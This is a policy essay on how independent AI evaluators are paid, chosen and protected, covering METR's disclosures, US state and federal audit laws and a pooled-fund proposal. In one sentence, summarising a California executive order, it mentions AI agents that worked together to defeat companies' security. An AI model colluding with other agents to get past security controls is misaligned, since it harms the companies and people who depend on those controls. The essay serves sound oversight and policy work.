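An evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to please its developer. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Even if the developer makes no threat, an evaluator with nine solid criticisms and a tenth that is arguable may drop the tenth if she thinks publishing it adds even a 5% chance of losing access to future models. She may tell herself that the evidence was thin. One such omission hardly matters, but many of them would bias the published findings in the developer's favor.

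A tiered system can add to the pressure on evaluators. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after SecureBio's current review, so SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to expand SecureBio's access and rights. There is no evidence that this has affected the review, but an evaluator whose access and rights were guaranteed would not face the same pressure.

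The best evidence of softening comes from METR's own disclosures. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR says that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needed good relationships with companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a clearer loss because a buyer or regulator may want to know which company manages its risks better.

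In the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried instead that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and it says this worry affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It also used about $400,000 of free API credits, which it would have had to find elsewhere if OpenAI had refused to cooperate. METR stands by the conclusions of both reports.

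However, METR has not always lost access after criticizing a developer. It said publicly in 2025 that it had too little time with o3, and OpenAI still invited it to test GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the models in the November agreement. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's complaints about missing data led OpenAI to provide more. A less established evaluator might not keep its access, since OpenAI would lose less by replacing it.

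METR's admissions show an effect on wording, presentation and the choice of what to include, but not that METR reversed a conclusion to please a company. Outsiders can't rule out larger changes elsewhere because they see only the final reports. To allow later checks, an evaluator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of her draft before the developer sees it. Once the information was no longer confidential, she could release the draft for readers to compare with the published version.

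## Laws and payment systems for independent evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the terms under which outside evaluators now work within each company, and no law requires either company to renew them. Lawmakers can take four decisions away from developers: whether anyone evaluates their systems, who qualifies to do it, who chooses and pays the evaluator, and what gets published. Most of the American laws passed so far deal mainly with who qualifies. Several rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria.

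### Duties and voluntary schemes

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers (the companies with the most advanced models) to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies, but that the law names no authority to decide who meets this standard. Unless a regulator or court intervenes, developers will probably judge for themselves whether their auditors qualify.

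| Measure | Status | Who must be evaluated | Who approves or registers evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No authority named |
| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | Nobody (a pilot with up to five IVOs) | Department of Consumer Protection |
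| California's November 2026 plan | Recommendations | Major frontier developers, continuously | The state |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Bill in Congress | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Not specified |

The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, so the law doesn't require a company to let outsiders check whether its chatbot gives the right voting deadlines. Connecticut's pilot is broader, because its independent verification organizations (IVOs) will assess AI systems against risk standards the state sets. A company that volunteers and passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

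California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. In 2025, the bill that became the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, at one point included a broader requirement for independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed it to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

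### California's two laws and its new plan

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO, but one that does may gain an advantage in court. If someone sues the company over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The law does not require it to publish its findings about any model. If it redacts its annual report, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

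AB 1405 covers a wider group, requiring anyone who checks a company's internal controls for compliance with California law to register from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. They must describe the audit's limitations in their reports and keep their records for at least ten years. A journalist who sends questions to a chatbot probably doesn't need to register, because she isn't checking internal controls.

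Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and to agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, instead of January 1, 2028, and open the registry of auditors in 2027.

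The order also produced a much stronger plan, which the agency published in November. The state would set minimum standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would give state regulators unredacted findings. The plan also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would be a large change from SB 813, which lets the company choose.

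None of California's plan is law, and the legislature returns on December 7. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has endorsed independent verification. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, where Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats.

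### Congress, the White House and Europe

Congress has produced many proposals but no law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan revised in November, is the least prescriptive.

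An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Developers couldn't silence an evaluator by threatening to sue, but people harmed by a careless audit couldn't sue the evaluator either. Democrats will control Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes bipartisan interest but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

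The administration prefers voluntary measures. President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord, which relies largely on steps such as internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

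A developer that missed this deadline would break no audit law, but it might still face consequences. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and said it would approve early customers one at a time. A government that can delay a launch has some power to enforce a voluntary promise. But it can also change its demands without a vote, and an evaluator can't rely on such a promise the way she could on a statutory right of access.

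The European Union also combines legal requirements with voluntary commitments. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but lets them do this themselves. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. Because so few evaluators are available, the exception for a failed search could matter a great deal.

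### Credit ratings before 2008

SB 813 lets a company choose and pay its own assessor, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Credit ratings are the standard example of its risks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. A bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and they gave top grades to securities backed by risky loans. Investors relied on those grades, and when the housing market collapsed, the securities lost much of their value.

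Shopping around can distort results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 30% chance of wrongly giving a weak security the top grade, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that asks only one agency has a 30% chance of getting the top grade, but if it can try all three and publish the best result, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

California bans payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient evaluator. The pressure on evaluators to be lenient is probably weaker in AI today than it was in finance, because developers can sell a model without a favorable report and some evaluators refuse their money. That pressure would grow if the law made a passing audit necessary for doing business. Illinois will start to require audits in 2028, so it needs to solve the payment problem more urgently than California does.

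### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI, so they could benefit from a system that guarantees evaluators an income. But the plan also restricts evaluators in many ways.

A public or nonprofit oversight body would first decide which organizations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work. An IVO that can assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically qualify to test hacking skills. A fund administrator under the same body would handle the money. It would have separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs could take part. Another public authority would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent accountant would audit its books every year.

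A law would then require companies to pay into the fund in advance. Fees would follow a sliding scale based on how much work a company's systems are likely to create, for example because the company often changes its models or evaluators need unusual access. The administrator would divide the money into five accounts: evaluations, a protected reserve, training and shared methods, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

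METR used free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigators spent them on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. With money from such a reserve, they could have paid for a different developer's model.

To assign an evaluation, the administrator would invite IVOs to submit plans that state the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject plans that did not meet the expertise or security requirements before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

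Under the plan, a company that considered an access request excessive could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. European law already gives online platforms a similar right to propose other data when researchers ask for access. If the evidence still fell short, the IVO could report that it could not reach a conclusion, so a company could not earn a pass by withholding information.

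The administrator would pay in stages, as the IVO finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its report. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. The oversight body would later check a mix of random cases, high-risk cases and cases with credible complaints. An IVO that reached unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and it could lose its status after repeated problems. The committee would also consider these reviews when assigning new work.

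Publication is the weakest part of the plan. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, and regulators and courts could get it when they had to act on it. The public would get only a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and the limitations, and anonymized trends across many evaluations. This is less than METR has published about several models under voluntary agreements. Other researchers could not check a result from the short statement and would have to trust the quality reviews.

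### An invented example

Suppose three companies, all invented, pay into a fund with a yearly budget of $10 million. It sets aside $6 million for evaluations, $1.5 million for the reserve, $1 million for training and methods, $0.5 million for public reporting and $1 million for administration. If the fees depended only on workload, company i would pay:

fee_i = budget × (workload_i / total workload)

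A start-up that creates a tenth of the work would then owe $1 million, which is 5% of its $20 million revenue. The administrator therefore caps every fee at 1% of revenue and divides the $800,000 shortfall between the other two companies in proportion to their workloads.

| Company | Revenue | Share of workload | Fee without the cap | Fee with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $10 billion | 60% | $6 million | $6.53 million |
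| Medium developer | $1 billion | 30% | $3 million | $3.27 million |
| Start-up | $20 million | 10% | $1 million | $0.2 million |

The large developer then finishes a new model, and four IVOs bid to evaluate it. Alder asks for $700,000 but has nowhere secure to keep confidential data. Birch asks for $900,000, but its director owns shares in the developer. Cedar and Dogwood both qualify, and they ask for $1 million and $1.1 million. Cedar evaluated the developer's previous model, so the committee gives the job to Dogwood. The developer would have preferred Cedar, whose last report was favorable, but that preference is not a valid objection.

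Dogwood receives $330,000 after collecting its data, $330,000 after delivering the evidence and $440,000 after submitting its report. Dogwood finds that the model's safeguards often fail in long conversations. The developer repairs them, and the reserve pays $200,000 for a new test. Dogwood's next job depends on how well it did this one, whereas under issuer-pays the developer could have hired Cedar from the start and permanently dropped Dogwood from its list.

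### What the precedents support

The fund borrows from several existing institutions, but none of them does everything the fund would do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies. A 2002 law requires those companies to pay for the board, which can take legal action if they don't. This is good evidence that a mandatory fee can support an independent overseer. However, the fee pays only for the overseer, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is not evidence that a central body can assign evaluators well.

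Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. A company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, so this system avoids the main problem with credit ratings. But the FDA reviews trials that the company itself has run or commissioned, whereas an IVO would do much of its own testing. The fees also give the industry some influence, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms with drug companies beforehand.

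Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million to cover the board's first six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust, not Meta, employs the board's members, and its trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early. Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome decision, but the board will need more from Meta when this money runs out. An AI company could set up a similar trust without waiting for a law. A mandatory fee would be safer in the long run because it would not depend on the company's goodwill.

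The closest precedent for assigning evaluations comes from Britain's financial regulator, which can appoint an independent expert to review a firm and make the firm pay for the review. But the regulator uses this power in particular cases, while a fund for AI would have to assign evaluations routinely.

### Levels of assurance

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator can reach only the conclusions that her access supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

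| Level | What the auditor can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on the company's information | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
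| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Take much less on trust and, at AAL-4, rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a developer runs a more dangerous model internally and doesn't mention it, an auditor at the lowest level might correctly report that the released model is safe without learning that the other one exists. An auditor at the second level would look at the whole company, including its internal uses of AI, and would be more likely to notice the other model. METR's current access at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the access evaluators had in most earlier evaluations.

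Each audit would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. This is a problem for yearly audits. Kalkar and colleagues cite a gap of about two months between a leading developer's model releases, so five or six new models could appear between Illinois audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic audits, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between.

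They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They are less specific about payment than Kalkar's team. They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. In the meantime, they suggest creating demand for audits through insurance and government purchasing. For example, a government could refuse to buy a model for its hospitals unless the developer had passed an audit.

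### Costs for small companies

Mandatory evaluation could favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. Illinois and the July version of the FRONTIER Act mostly avoid this problem by covering only the largest developers, so the start-up in the example would owe nothing under either.

Kalkar's team proposes covering companies that use AI as well as those that build it, which would spread costs further. The duty would apply only to risky uses. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants might need an IVO, while one that uses the same model to draft emails would not. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept reports written for similar requirements where practicable, so that companies don't pay for the same audit twice.

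One of California's recommendations would make independent evaluation more expensive. The state would fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. At a rate of 10%, for example, a $1 million audit would cost $1.1 million. A tax on developers' revenue could raise the same money without increasing the cost of audits.

### Too few evaluators

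Wiblin, who supports California's plan, warns that there are not yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every developer in depth. Apollo Research's assessment of a single subject at OpenAI could take 24 person-months. At that rate, two assessments a year at each of five developers would take roughly 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time. Covering five subjects instead of one would take about 100 people.

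A hundred people is not many for an industry of this size, but few people have the right skills, and developers want to hire them too. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in related fields. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the supply further. California's 12-month rule, for example, will keep some former employees from evaluating the systems they know best.

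Guaranteed work would make it easier for evaluators to hire and train people, and the proposed fund has an account for training. Illinois has left 18 months between passing its law and the first year of audits. If too few evaluators are ready by then, regulators could have the riskiest systems audited first. That would be better than approving unqualified auditors to meet a deadline, because a poor audit can reassure people who would otherwise have been careful.

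### Immature methods

Evaluation methods may change too quickly for a law to rely on them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while late ones may leave the public unprotected. For example, if a 2024 law had required a minimum score on SWE-bench Verified, it would have depended on a test that OpenAI has since stopped using.

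Lawmakers can avoid this by writing duties into the law and leaving the choice of tests to a body that can revise them. SB 813 does this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by requiring an IVO to say when no reliable method exists for a question, and by phasing in new duties as researchers validate the methods. These safeguards answer much of the objection, provided that courts and buyers don't take a pass to cover more than the evaluator said it does. A company with a certificate for one version of a chatbot will be tempted to advertise the whole brand as safe.

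### Capture by industry or government

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control over the people who are supposed to oversee it. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. A pooled fund would relieve much of that pressure by taking the choice of auditor away from the companies.

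AI companies can influence evaluation in ways other than payment. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' staff share ideas about which dangers matter, so an evaluator could overlook the same problems as the developer without being paid to. The companies will also help shape the rules, because SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies alongside safety experts. Competitors may expose each other's excuses, but they share an interest in cheap and undemanding audits.

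A fund would also concentrate power in its administrator. A developer that influences its own evaluator affects only its own reports, but an administrator under political pressure could affect every evaluation in the country. A government that wants to favor or punish an AI company might try to influence which evaluators are assigned to it. Fixed terms for committee members, published rules and a right of appeal would make interference harder to hide. Lawmakers could also let evaluators test released models outside the system, so that readers could compare those results with the official findings.

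### The burden of proof

Some campaigners against superintelligent AI object to evaluation regimes altogether. They argue that developers should have to show their work is safe before continuing. Under the present system, they say, a developer may go ahead unless someone else shows that a model is dangerous, so evaluators do work the developer should have to do, often with charitable or public money. They also argue that evaluations are of little use unless the law stops dangerous models, and that evaluations draw effort away from passing such laws.

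The complaint about the current system is largely fair. Illinois's law requires an audit, but an audit is different from permission to release a model. The complaint is less convincing as an argument against evaluation itself, because if a law made developers prove safety, competent people would still have to check the proof. Legislators can also pass such a law more easily if those people already exist.

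California's plan and the MONITOR Act both depend on evaluators. As Wiblin describes it, California's plan would shift part of the burden to the company, which would have to prove that it complied with the state's standards. If it could not, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that fails in a certain dangerous way in more than 1% of cases, and an evaluator sees no such failures in 100 random trials. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the state must prove the model is dangerous, it can't act on this result. If the company must prove the model is safe, it can't release the model until it has paid for about 200 more trials without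 a failure. This gives the company a reason to allow evaluators more time and access, whereas under the present system it can benefit from allowing them less.

The law also has to specify what happens after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress. The bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found a serious but smaller danger could report it, but the developer could still release the model.
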